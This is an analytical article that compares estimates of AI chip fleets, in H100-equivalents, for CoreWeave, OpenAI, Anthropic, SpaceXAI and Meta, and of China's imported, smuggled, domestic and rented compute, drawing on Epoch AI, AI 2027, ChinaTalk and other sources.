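CoreWeave has disclosed both its GPUs and its megawatts, which makes it the best test of these wattages. The prospectus it filed in March 2025 gives the following totals, according to Epoch AI:

| End of year | GPUs | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 megawatts |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 megawatts |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 megawatts |

CoreWeave therefore added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts in 2024:

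290 megawatts ÷ 197,000 = 1,472 watts per GPU

This assumes that CoreWeave retired no GPUs that year. Nearly all the new GPUs must have been H100s or H200s, because CoreWeave did not deploy Blackwells until early 2025. The result is within 2% of the figure based on server specifications. It also suggests that CoreWeave reports IT power. If the 290 megawatts included cooling at a PUE of 1.3, only about 1,130 watts would remain for each GPU, less than one GPU's share of the server's power needs.

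The same division gives just 588 watts per GPU for 2022, when the fleet included many older and smaller cards. Average wattage can therefore also indicate which chips a company has.

For 2025, CoreWeave disclosed only its power, which rose from 360 megawatts at the start of the year to 420, 470, 590 and 850 at the end of each quarter. Epoch assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and that the lag between purchase and use shrank from one quarter to about five weeks during the year. On these assumptions, the 490 megawatts added in 2025 powered about 247,000 GPUs, bringing the operating fleet to 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100e.

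Epoch's 90% interval for that fleet, 758,000 to 805,000 H100e, looks too narrow. It allows for errors in Nvidia's sales mix, the lag and the wattages, but not for the possibility that CoreWeave bought a different mix from everyone else. The new GPUs would amount to 333,000 H100e if they were all Hoppers (333,000 chips), but about 590,000 H100e if they were all GB200s (234,000 chips).

CoreWeave also owned GPUs that were waiting for power at the end of the year. Including them, Epoch estimates that it owned 520,000 GPUs, or 852,000 H100e. In its explanation, Epoch gives the number of waiting GPUs as 79,000, but adding those to the 497,000 would give 576,000. The 79,000 is about what CoreWeave would have needed for the whole first quarter of 2026. Under its method, Epoch counts only the 40% or so of those that CoreWeave would have bought by the end of December. Adding these roughly 30,000 GPUs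 gives about 527,000, which is much closer to the published total.

Epoch checked the estimate of CoreWeave's running fleet against the company's revenue. It assumed that each Hopper chip rents for $2 an hour and each Blackwell for $3, and that customers pay for 80% of the hours. On those assumptions, the fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, 3% less than the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

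This check is only a weak test of Epoch's estimate of how many GPUs CoreWeave added in 2025. At those rates, the 250,000 GPUs that CoreWeave had already disclosed for the end of 2024 would alone bring in $3.5 billion. If the company had added a fifth fewer GPUs in 2025 than Epoch estimates, the calculated revenue would fall by only 6%.

### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief put the company's capacity at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025 (Friar, 2026).

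Epoch AI converts these figures using Nvidia's sales mix, since OpenAI used few chips from other makers before 2026. OpenAI mostly rents capacity on multi-year contracts, so it keeps older chips as new ones arrive. Epoch therefore assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, allowing for the lag between sale and deployment.

Estimators have to weight the mix by power, because larger chips use more of each megawatt. Suppose Nvidia sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip. A customer that bought the same mix would use 60 of every 100 megawatts for 40,000 of the larger chips and the other 40 for 40,000 of the smaller ones.

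At the end of 2025, Epoch's model has 1.48 Hoppers in OpenAI's fleet for every Blackwell. Leaving out the older A100s, the estimate works out by hand as follows:

- 1.48 Hoppers draw 2,150 watts and count as 1.48 H100e.
- One GB200 draws 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100e.
- Together they provide 4.01 H100e for 4,240 watts, or about 945 H100e per megawatt.
- 1,900 megawatts × 945 = 1.80 million H100e, from about 1.1 million physical GPUs.

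Epoch's simulated median is slightly lower, at 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Its estimates for all three years show how newer chips raised the computing power of each megawatt:

| End of year | Disclosed power | Estimated H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 384,000 | 640 |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.74 million | 916 |

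OpenAI's electrical power roughly tripled each year, while its computing power roughly quadrupled. Rounding matters most for the first year, when 0.2 gigawatts could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25. For 2025, it changes the result by less than 3%.

The overhead factor and the deployment lag matter more for 2025. Epoch's range for the overhead factor is 1.00 to 1.35. Raising it from 1.14 to 1.35 would lower the estimate to about 1.47 million H100e, because each GPU would use more of the available power. A longer lag would mean more of the chips running in December were Hoppers. Epoch estimates that the lag could change computing power per megawatt by between -17% and +16%.

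OpenAI did not say whether its gigawatts include cooling. Epoch gives a 90% chance that they are IT power, which technology companies quote more often. If they are building power, the estimate has to be divided by the PUE:

- PUE of 1.1: 1.74 million ÷ 1.1 = 1.58 million H100e
- PUE of 1.7: 1.74 million ÷ 1.7 = 1.02 million H100e

Epoch considers a figure of just over 1 million surprisingly low. The estimate from OpenAI's cloud spending supports this view, since its 90% interval starts at 1.14 million. If the power figure covers the whole building and the building is efficient, the result would be 1.58 million, which the spending estimate doesn't rule out.

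### Anthropic and Project Rainier

Epoch's estimate for Anthropic starts from a less reliable figure, the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's memo. OpenAI had an interest in making its competitor look small, so Epoch allows a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch still thinks OpenAI was almost certainly right to claim far more computing power than Anthropic, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money by the end of 2025.

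Anthropic's prospectus doesn't settle the matter, because it gives neither gigawatts nor the share of each type of chip, as Tom's Hardware reports.

Epoch assumes that Trainium2s accounted for 52% of Anthropic's power. It treats the remaining Nvidia chips and TPUs as one group because their computing power per megawatt is nearly the same. The calculation is:

- Trainium2s: 52% × about 760 H100e per megawatt = 396
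- Nvidia chips and TPUs: 48% × 977 H100e per megawatt = 469
- Whole fleet: about 865 H100e per megawatt
- 1,377 megawatts × 865 = 1.19 million H100e

The 90% interval is 842,000 to 1.72 million chips. Most of its width comes from uncertainty about the memo's power figure. At a fixed 865 chips per megawatt, varying the power from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts moves the estimate from 865,000 to 1.64 million. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

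Project Rainier, Amazon's data centres for Anthropic, provides some independent support. Epoch estimates that the Indiana campus had about 700,000 Trainium2s at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. At 871 watts each, the Trainium2s would draw about 610 megawatts. Amazon also has a site in Mississippi with the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s. At least one analyst says it also holds Trainiums for Anthropic, but Epoch is less sure that Anthropic is the only user.

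The two sites suggest that Anthropic had Trainium2 chips equivalent to 500,000 to 700,000 H100s, not counting the TPUs and Nvidia GPUs it rented elsewhere. This makes a total far below 842,000 H100 equivalents unlikely, but it can't show whether the total was 1 million or 1.5 million.

Amazon's count of 1.4 million Trainium2s provides another check. That many chips would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. If Trainium2s used half of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts, Anthropic was using about 58% of Amazon's supply, which is plausible because it was by far the largest outside customer. If they used 80%, Anthropic would have needed more than 90% of the supply.

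### Counting chips at Colossus

For SpaceXAI, estimators can count chips site by site, because nearly all the chips SpaceX owns are at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, near Memphis. Company statements give the number of chips, and satellite images help estimators work out when the chips started running.

The 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells at Colossus 1 come to about 276,000 H100e. Epoch AI (2026) puts the site's IT power at 340 megawatts. At the wattages in the first table, those chips would draw about 350 megawatts, so the power and the chip count agree. When Anthropic later announced that it would rent the site, it gave figures of more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs, which are also consistent with this count.

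At Colossus 2, the main uncertainty is timing. In an image from 8 September 2025, Epoch AI (2026) counted 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to support about 200 megawatts, but the gas turbines at a power plant across the state line in Mississippi didn't look fully connected. By 19 October the turbines looked fully connected, and there was little construction around them.

SpaceX's prospectus later described a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s and 210 megawatts. That is close to what the chillers could support, so Epoch concluded that this cluster was running by October. Epoch needed both sources because the filing doesn't give the date and the images don't show the type or number of chips.

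Colossus 1 and this first cluster add up to 554,000 H100e. SpaceX also installed a second cluster of 110,000 Blackwells, equivalent to 278,000 H100e, which Epoch thinks came online by April 2026. Images suggest it was not running in January, but Epoch gives a one-in-three chance that part of it was already running on 31 December. Epoch also adds about 61,000 H100e for smaller sites and rented chips.

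Epoch AI gives two slightly different totals for SpaceXAI at the end of 2025:

| Epoch publication | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology | 635,000 H100e | 587,000–787,000 |
| Announcement of 9 September 2026 | 615,000 H100e | 551,000–700,000 |

The 615,000 in Epoch AI's announcement is exactly the sum of 554,000 and 61,000, with nothing added for the second cluster. Allowing for the chance that some of the second cluster was running would explain the higher median. Epoch gives no reason for the difference, and the models probably differ in other ways, since the lower interval starts below 554,000. The medians differ by only 3%, and SpaceXAI ranks fifth among the developers with either one.

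Images are less conclusive for the next expansion. The prospectus described at least 220,000 more GB300s and over 400 more megawatts at Colossus 2. In an image from 15 June 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found enough cooling for about 850 megawatts of IT power and enough turbines for about 900. Epoch AI considered this good evidence that SpaceX had completed the expansion. But cooling and turbines indicate how many chips the site could run, and satellite images don't show whether the racks inside are full.

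### Capacity disclosed since mid-2026

Including that expansion, Epoch estimates that the two Colossus sites held about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026. It subtracts Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents, to get about 1.1 million for SpaceXAI. That figure is probably too high, because Anthropic also rents part of Colossus 2.

*SpaceX*, a post on the blog robonomics, quotes a revised prospectus that gives Anthropic's combined capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 as about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. If 230,000 of those make up all of Colossus 1, the other 95,000 are at Colossus 2. Assuming those 95,000 are Blackwells, Anthropic's total is about 516,000 H100e, which leaves SpaceXAI with roughly 0.9 million. Under the original contract, at $15 billion a year, Anthropic would then pay about $3.30 per H100e-hour, not the $6.10 implied by Colossus 1 alone.

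SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity on 30 September 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue* (2026). Converting this to a number of chips is difficult because SpaceX seems to count more than IT power. It reported 1.0 gigawatt for 31 March, when Colossus 1 and the first two clusters of Colossus 2 would have drawn about 0.8 gigawatts by Epoch's wattages. The other 0.2 gigawatts or so could be cooling, or capacity that was ready before its chips were.

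If the 1.7 gigawatts were all IT power, they would support about 1.8 million H100e at the average efficiency of the Colossus sites in mid-2026. If the 1.7-gigawatt figure overstates IT power as much as the March figure seems to, the total is closer to 1.5 million. SpaceXAI itself could use far fewer chips than either estimate, because Anthropic has expanded its contract and Google was due to begin renting 110,000 GPUs in October.

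CoreWeave (2026) reported over 1.7 gigawatts of active power on the same date, double the amount at the start of the year. If all roughly 850 new megawatts went to GB300s, CoreWeave added about 380,000 GPUs and had around 1.75 million H100e running. The estimate is rough because some of the new capacity went to Rubin GPUs, for which Epoch has published no wattage. CoreWeave expects more than 1.85 gigawatts by the end of 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026).

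CoreWeave also reported over 4.6 gigawatts of contracted power. This is a much poorer guide to how many chips it has, because it includes capacity that the company has signed for but can't yet use. Using it instead of active power would overstate the number of chips by a factor of 2.7.

The newest figures for the two largest renters of chips are forecasts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, shows Anthropic growing from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 in 2026 and 9.5 in 2027. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026. If each megawatt supported 865 H100e, as in Anthropic's 2025 fleet, 5 gigawatts would support about 4.3 million H100e, and newer chips would raise that number.

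Anthropic was probably far from 5 gigawatts in mid-2026. Its second-quarter spending on computing would pay for an average of 1.3 to 2.2 million H100e, depending on the price, or 1.5 to 2.5 gigawatts at the same efficiency. To reach 5 gigawatts by December, it would have to at least double its capacity.

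## Where estimates of the same fleets disagree

Epoch AI estimates that Meta's chips at the end of 2024 amounted to 829,000 H100e, of which 562,000 H100e were running and 248,000 H100e were available to its AI lab. Another estimator's count of owned chips could be about three times the last figure without contradicting Epoch AI. Estimates for different dates can also differ because the world's stock of AI chips grew by nearly 10% a month in 2025.

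Estimates of chip sales go out of date quickly. In October 2024, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had sold roughly 3 million H100e since the start of 2022, but the estimate covered only the ten quarters to July 2024. Nvidia earned $111 billion from data centres in those quarters and another $66 billion in the next two, so by January 2025 the same method should have given a total about 60% higher. The estimate also allowed for an H100 price between $20,000 and $40,000, a range that alone can double or halve the count. Epoch's current range for 2024 is $25,000 to $32,000.

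### Two counts for the end of 2024

The AI 2027 forecast, published in April 2025, and Epoch's September 2026 model both include estimates for December 2024, in nearly the same unit. AI 2027 gives Google's and Meta's fleets as shares of the world total, which the table converts into H100e.

| Fleet | Basis | AI 2027 | Epoch AI | Epoch's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | Sold | 8.5 million | 6.7 million | Not given |
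| Google | Owned | 1.8 million | 1.36 million | 1.09–1.71 million |
| Meta | Owned | 1.1 million | 829,000 | 658,000–1.05 million |
| Google DeepMind | Usable | 540,000 | 420,000 | 214,000–775,000 |
| Meta's AI lab | Usable | 330,000 | 248,000 | 124,000–480,000 |
| OpenAI | Usable | 460,000 | 384,000 | 276,000–485,000 |
| Anthropic | Usable | 360,000 | 209,000 | 145,000–298,000 |
| xAI | Usable | 200,000 | 203,000 | 171,000–237,000 |

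AI 2027 and Epoch differ on the size of Google's and Meta's fleets almost entirely because they differ on the world total. AI 2027 gives Google 21% of the world's stock and Meta 13%, while Epoch gives them 20% and 12%. The two also agree that each company's AI lab could use about 30% of the company's chips. AI 2027 assumed that fraction, while Epoch reached it by subtracting the chips that were not yet running and giving the labs 44 to 45% of the rest.

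AI 2027's world total is probably too high because of its starting stock. Its figure for the end of 2023 is 4 million H100e, including 2 million made that year, which leaves 2 million from before 2023. An A100 counts as about 0.32 H100e, so those 2 million would equal more than 6 million A100s. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the year to January 2023 was $15.0 billion. After subtracting a fifth for networking, that would buy about a million A100s at $12,500 each, or 300,000 H100e. Google's TPUs and Nvidia's earlier sales would add to this, but hardly by 1.7 million H100e. With a starting stock of 500,000 H100e, AI 2027's total would be 7 million, close to Epoch's.

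Meta's own forecast is a reason to doubt both figures for its fleet. In January 2024 the company expected to have the equivalent of 600,000 Hoppers by the end of the year. Epoch estimates Meta's Nvidia chips alone at 603,000 H100e, and AMD chips add about 220,000. If Meta's forecast included the AMD chips, either the company exceeded it by more than a third or Epoch's total is too high.

The estimates differ most, in relative terms, for Anthropic. AI 2027 says that much of Anthropic's computing power had just arrived in a cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips from Amazon. But Epoch counts only about 300,000 Trainium2s for all of Amazon's customers in the whole of 2024, so AI 2027 seems to have included a cluster that Amazon was still building. Those 400,000 chips would be equivalent to 263,000 H100e, and without them Anthropic would have had fewer than 100,000 H100e. Epoch's estimate of 209,000,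 which is based on spending, falls between the totals with and without the cluster.

The near-perfect match for xAI is partly luck. AI 2027 counted a cluster of 200,000 H100s as complete, while Epoch estimates that 167,000 Hoppers were running on 31 December and adds 34,000 H100e at other sites.

AI 2027 also made projections for the following year, and its world total was much more accurate than its figures for some companies. It projected a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, 10% below Epoch's later estimate. It projected that Google would add 2.2 million H100e, but Epoch's figures imply 3.6 million. For xAI it projected 1.3 million, based on the company's announced spending of about $30 billion, but xAI's Colossus grew by about 390,000.

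### OpenAI's bills and its gigawatts

Estimates can also disagree when they come from the same team and cover the same date. Epoch's spending-based estimate of OpenAI's compute is about a third higher than its power-based estimate for the end of 2024, but slightly lower for the end of 2025.

Fitting a smooth growth curve to OpenAI's reported bills for 2024 and 2025 gives its spending rate at the end of each year. Dividing that rate by the fleet size estimated from power gives the hourly price at which the two methods would agree.

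| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual spending rate | $10.2 billion | $24.4 billion |
| Fleet estimated from spending | 506,000 H100e | 1.64 million H100e |
| Fleet estimated from power | 384,000 H100e | 1.74 million H100e |
| Price at which they would agree | $3.03 per H100e-hour | $1.60 per H100e-hour |

The $3.03 for 2024 is close to what one-year H100 rentals cost in 2023, before prices fell. The two methods therefore agree if OpenAI was still paying 2023 prices, which is plausible for a company that rents on multi-year contracts.

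If so, OpenAI would have kept paying those prices in 2025. The older 384,000 H100e would have cost $10.2 billion of the $24.4 billion, leaving $14.2 billion for the 1.36 million H100e that OpenAI added. That works out to $1.20 per H100e per hour, slightly below the $1.30 to $1.60 that SemiAnalysis found for three-year contracts in August 2025. A very large customer with longer contracts might have paid that little, so old contracts can explain the disagreement, but only just.

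Rounding explains some of the difference too. OpenAI's 0.6 gigawatts could have been as much as 0.65 before rounding, which would raise the power estimate to 416,000 and close a quarter of the gap.

The rest of the gap probably comes from guessing how fast OpenAI grew within the year. AI 2027 inferred from reports of OpenAI's costs that the company rented an average of 250,000 H100s during 2024. The power estimates for the start and end of that year imply an average of 210,000 to 240,000, depending on how the growth was spread over the year. The cost and power estimates nearly agree on the average and diverge only for 31 December, which supports Epoch's preference for the power figure on that date. The close match a year later adds less support than it seems to, because the spending method's interval for 2025 is wide enough to include power figures that match much less closely.

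### Anthropic's smaller bill

It is also hard to reconcile Anthropic spending 42% as much as OpenAI in 2025 with reports that it has 75% as much electrical capacity. Besides late growth and cheaper chips, Epoch AI suggests that less efficient chips and accounting differences could explain the mismatch. Each factor's contribution can be estimated from figures in the earlier sections.

| Measure | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
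|---|---|
| Spending in 2025, from press reports | 42% |
| Spending in 2025, with the $7.3 billion from Anthropic's prospectus | 45% |
| Spending rate at the end of 2025 | 43–48% |
| Computing power, in H100e | 68% |
| Electrical power | About 75% |

Growth late in the year makes little difference. Anthropic's spending rate at the end of 2025 was between $9.9 and $13.4 billion a year, and the midpoint is 48% of OpenAI's $24.4 billion. But OpenAI was also growing, and if its spending was already speeding up towards the $50 billion it planned for 2026, its year-end rate was about $27 billion and Anthropic's midpoint was 43% of that.

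Less efficient chips, mainly Trainium2s, account for the difference between 75% and 68%.

Cheaper chips have to explain most of the remaining gap. To rent 68% as much computing power as OpenAI for 43 to 48% as much money, Anthropic must have paid 30 to 37% less per H100e-hour. That discount is believable, because SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed, and Amazon's Trainium2s are also cheap to buy. If three-quarters of Anthropic's fleet cost 40% less than Nvidia's chips, the average saving would be 30%.

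Two further possibilities would widen the gap between the figures. OpenAI's memo may understate its rival's capacity, so the true share may be above 75%. Anthropic's bill also includes cloud-hosted inference, which OpenAI's does not, and removing it would bring Anthropic's share of spending below 42%. The discount on custom chips is therefore the only one of these explanations large enough to reconcile the figures, and the price of Trainium2 rentals would be the best test of it.

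### Omdia's lower total and the problem of shared inputs

Omdia's estimate of Nvidia's total sales in 2024 is well below Epoch AI's. Epoch suggests that Omdia's estimate may cover only part of the year, since it was published before the year ended. Dividing Omdia's 1.2 million Hoppers for the five hyperscalers by the 51% share that Epoch's conversion gives them yields a total of about 2.35 million, 13% below Epoch's 2.7 million. The size of this gap is consistent with a partial count, since a count that stopped at the end of October would miss a sixth of the year.

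A lag could have the same effect. Omdia works partly from server shipments, which come after Nvidia's sales, so in a growing market its count for the year will be lower than one based on those sales, even if both are accurate.

Epoch takes only the ratios between companies from Omdia, so Omdia's low total has little effect on Epoch's figures. But shared sources make agreement between estimates hard to interpret. AI 2027 built its 2024 figures on Omdia's estimates of server spending and on ranges that Epoch had published for January 2024. Epoch's current model starts from Omdia and Bloomberg, and its 2024 estimate also used Bloomberg. AI 2027 and Epoch both give Meta an eighth of the world's stock, but those figures rest partly on the same analysts' estimates.

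Suppose two estimates each have a typical error of 30%. If the errors are unrelated, the average of the two estimates has an error of about 21%. If instead both rely on one source whose error is 25%, and each adds a separate error of about 17%, each still has an error of about 30%, because unrelated errors add as squares (25² + 17² is roughly 30²). But averaging reduces only the separate errors, so the average has an error of about 28%, which is only slightly better than either estimate alone.

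Comparing estimates is more useful when they rest on different kinds of evidence. The figures for OpenAI's power capacity in gigawatts come from OpenAI, and the figures for its bills come from press reports, so a mistake in one should not appear in the other. But the two methods share an assumption about how fast OpenAI's chips are, and neither covers chips that a company obtains without a contract or a disclosure.

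### What China bought openly

Records are weakest for Chinese buyers, partly because US export controls have repeatedly changed what they can buy. In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of the A100 and its successors. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips but almost the same computing speed. The United States banned those a year later, and Nvidia designed the much slower H20, which it sold until a new licensing rule in April 2025.

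Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's official sales to China since 2022 at 400,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses Epoch's data to break these sales down by chip. Its total is slightly higher, possibly because it also includes A100s sold in 2020 and 2021.

| Chip | Number sold to China | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
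| H20 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |
| Total | 1.93 million | 441,000 |

The H20 makes up more than three-quarters of the chips but only half of the computing power, because each one counts as 0.15 H100e. The H20 also distorts estimates based on spending. Chinese customers paid almost $18 billion for their H20s, or about $80,000 per H100e. Dividing that sum by an H100's price of $25,000 would give 720,000 H100e, more than three times too many. Counting in H100e also understates how useful the H20 is for running finished models, which its fast memory makes it good at. ChinaTalk argues that it may beat an H100 at this work.

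Omdia's figures for single companies need the same care, because they count the H20 as a Hopper chip. Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each bought about 230,000 Hopper chips in 2024, close to Meta's 224,000. If all of ByteDance's were H20s, though, they came to about 34,000 H100e. Epoch assigns official sales to Chinese customers as a group, so it has no figures for individual Chinese companies to compare with Omdia's.

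The disputed figure of 50,000 Hopper chips for the developer DeepSeek has the same weakness. It could mean anything from 7,500 H100e, if the chips were all H20s, to 50,000, if they were H100s or H800s. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, DeepSeek's parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, already had 1,000 GPUs in 2019 and later spent roughly $180 million on two data centres, when only four other Chinese companies had as many chips. Even if all that money had gone on A100s at $12,500 each, it would have bought only about 14,000, or 4,500 H100e. These early purchases therefore don't show how many Hoppers DeepSeek acquired afterwards.

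### How Epoch estimated smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is larger than Nvidia's official sales to China. Epoch used two methods to reach this estimate, one that follows chips out of legitimate supply chains and one that counts sellers inside China.

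The first route starts by adding up alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, which total 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for most of the H100e total. US prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. Epoch converts that to 141,000 H100e. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100e.

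Epoch then reduces the total for chips that may never have reached China and for false or exaggerated reports, and divides by the share of smuggling that anyone detects. A simplified version works as follows:

- Three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's and all of the rest come to about 191,000 H100e.
- If reports are 80% accurate, that leaves 153,000.
- If a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, the true total is 153,000 ÷ 0.25 = 612,000.
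- If 80% comes to light, the total is 191,000, and if only 10% does, it is 1.5 million.

Epoch's full simulation gives 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of that width comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, and Epoch bases its figure loosely on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The second route multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells, a method taken from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and the sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. For that year, Epoch assumes that there were 38 to 150 sellers and that a typical seller sold 204 to 12,000 chips. The geometric means of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each,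 which gives 118,000 chips. Epoch also assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the figure to about 143,000. For 2024 and 2025 together, its simulation of this route gives 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch combines the routes by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the first. This makes the result look more certain than the evidence justifies. An unusually low draw from one route is seldom paired with an equally low draw from the other, so averaging raises the bottom of the interval to 290,000, above the bottom of either route's own interval. The two routes don't provide the independent evidence that would justify this, because several named cases appear in both lists. Some of the chips on sale may also be the ones in the indictment, since black-market sellers in China favoured Supermicro's servers. Picking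 one route or the other at random for each draw would give an interval of roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e is lower but not independent, because it adds ChinaTalk's own simulation for 2025 to the CNAS figure of 140,000 chips for 2024. It counts all 140,000 as H100s, although about a third of the chips in the CNAS model are A100s. With Epoch's conversion, the 140,000 chips come to 103,000 H100e. Epoch assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, a larger share than in ChinaTalk's simulation, which is why the two estimates differ more in H100e than in chips.

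Smuggling on this scale would not change the world total, because Nvidia booked these chips as sales. If Epoch is right that the chips left through server makers and small Asian clouds, they reduce only the large remainder that Epoch labels "Other", not its figures for the hyperscalers.

### Chips made in China or rented abroad

ChinaTalk adds up every source of China's computing power. Epoch's figures cover all but the last.

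| Source | ChinaTalk, H100e | ChinaTalk's 90% range | Epoch AI, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | About 400,000 from Nvidia |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million | 660,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | About 735,000 from Huawei and Cambricon |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Not estimated |

Epoch and ChinaTalk both estimate that the chips inside China total about 1.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk counts fewer smuggled chips and more Chinese-made ones, and these differences cancel out. The totals also match partly because ChinaTalk takes its figures for legal imports and Huawei chips from Epoch.

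Huawei's 700,000 H100e consist of about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the faster 910Cs, sold since the start of 2024. Epoch bases these numbers on press reports and analysts' estimates and assumes that Huawei sold every chip it made. The chips' rated speed also overstates their performance in practice. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) describes their software as prone to malfunction, especially in large clusters.

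IFP, a Washington think tank, also put China's output of AI chips at only 1 to 4% of American production in 2025. If American production was about 13 million H100e, that is 130,000 to 530,000 H100e. IFP derives its figure from China's capacity to make processor dies and high-bandwidth memory, whereas ChinaTalk counts finished chips, so only ChinaTalk's count would include chips that Huawei assembled from imported parts. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about dies, calculating that less than half of the advanced capacity at SMIC, China's leading foundry, could supply millions of them. Memory would then be the tighter limit.

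Rented chips are the least certain part of these estimates. US rules restrict where chips can be shipped but mostly let foreign customers use them over the internet. For example, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is about 38,000 H100e, slightly more than ByteDance's 230,000 Hoppers would provide if they were all H20s.

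ChinaTalk reached its figure of 1.03 million by adding ranges for known projects in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, then multiplying the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives bounds of 670,000 and about 9 million H100e, a range that mainly reflects how little anyone outside the cloud companies knows. The owners' totals already include these chips.

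A companion article in ChinaTalk estimates the total from how much computing China's AI services need, and gets 2.8 million H100e, the same as the sum of the four sources. The two authors worked separately, so the match gives the figure some support. But the sum has a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and the companion article describes its own method as the less precise of the two, so the estimates could easily have differed by a million.

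### New evidence in 2026

In January 2026 the US government began considering individual applications to export the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. Nvidia restarted production for Chinese customers in March, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). The Chinese government discourages such purchases but made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

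The new policy has added little so far. H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, which is fewer than 36,000 chips at $25,000 each. In November, *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (The Korea Times, 2026) still described American conditions and Chinese reluctance as obstacles.

Estimates of smuggling have risen. SemiAnalysis now believes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, and says the US Commerce Department reached a similar conclusion. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips by dividing by the rated power of the GPU alone. SemiAnalysis did not say what its gigawatts include, and the choice matters:

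| Meaning of 1.5 gigawatts | If all were Hoppers | If all were Blackwells |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the GPUs alone | 2.1 million H100e | 3.8 million H100e |
| IT power, with servers and networks | 1.0 million H100e | 1.8 million H100e |

If SemiAnalysis meant IT power, a mostly Hopper fleet would fall inside Epoch's interval, and some of the excess could be chips smuggled in 2026. If it meant the power of the GPUs alone, Epoch's estimate is far too low.

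Nvidia calls smuggling insignificant. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* put diversion at less than half of one percent in recent court cases. Half a percent of the 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 would be 65,000. But court cases set only a minimum, and even that is uncertain. In the Supermicro case, Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* distinguishes the front company's $2.5 billion of purchases from the $510 million of servers that prosecutors specifically describe as diverted to China. At Epoch's conversion rate, $2.5 billion is about 141,000 H100e and $510 million is about 29,000.

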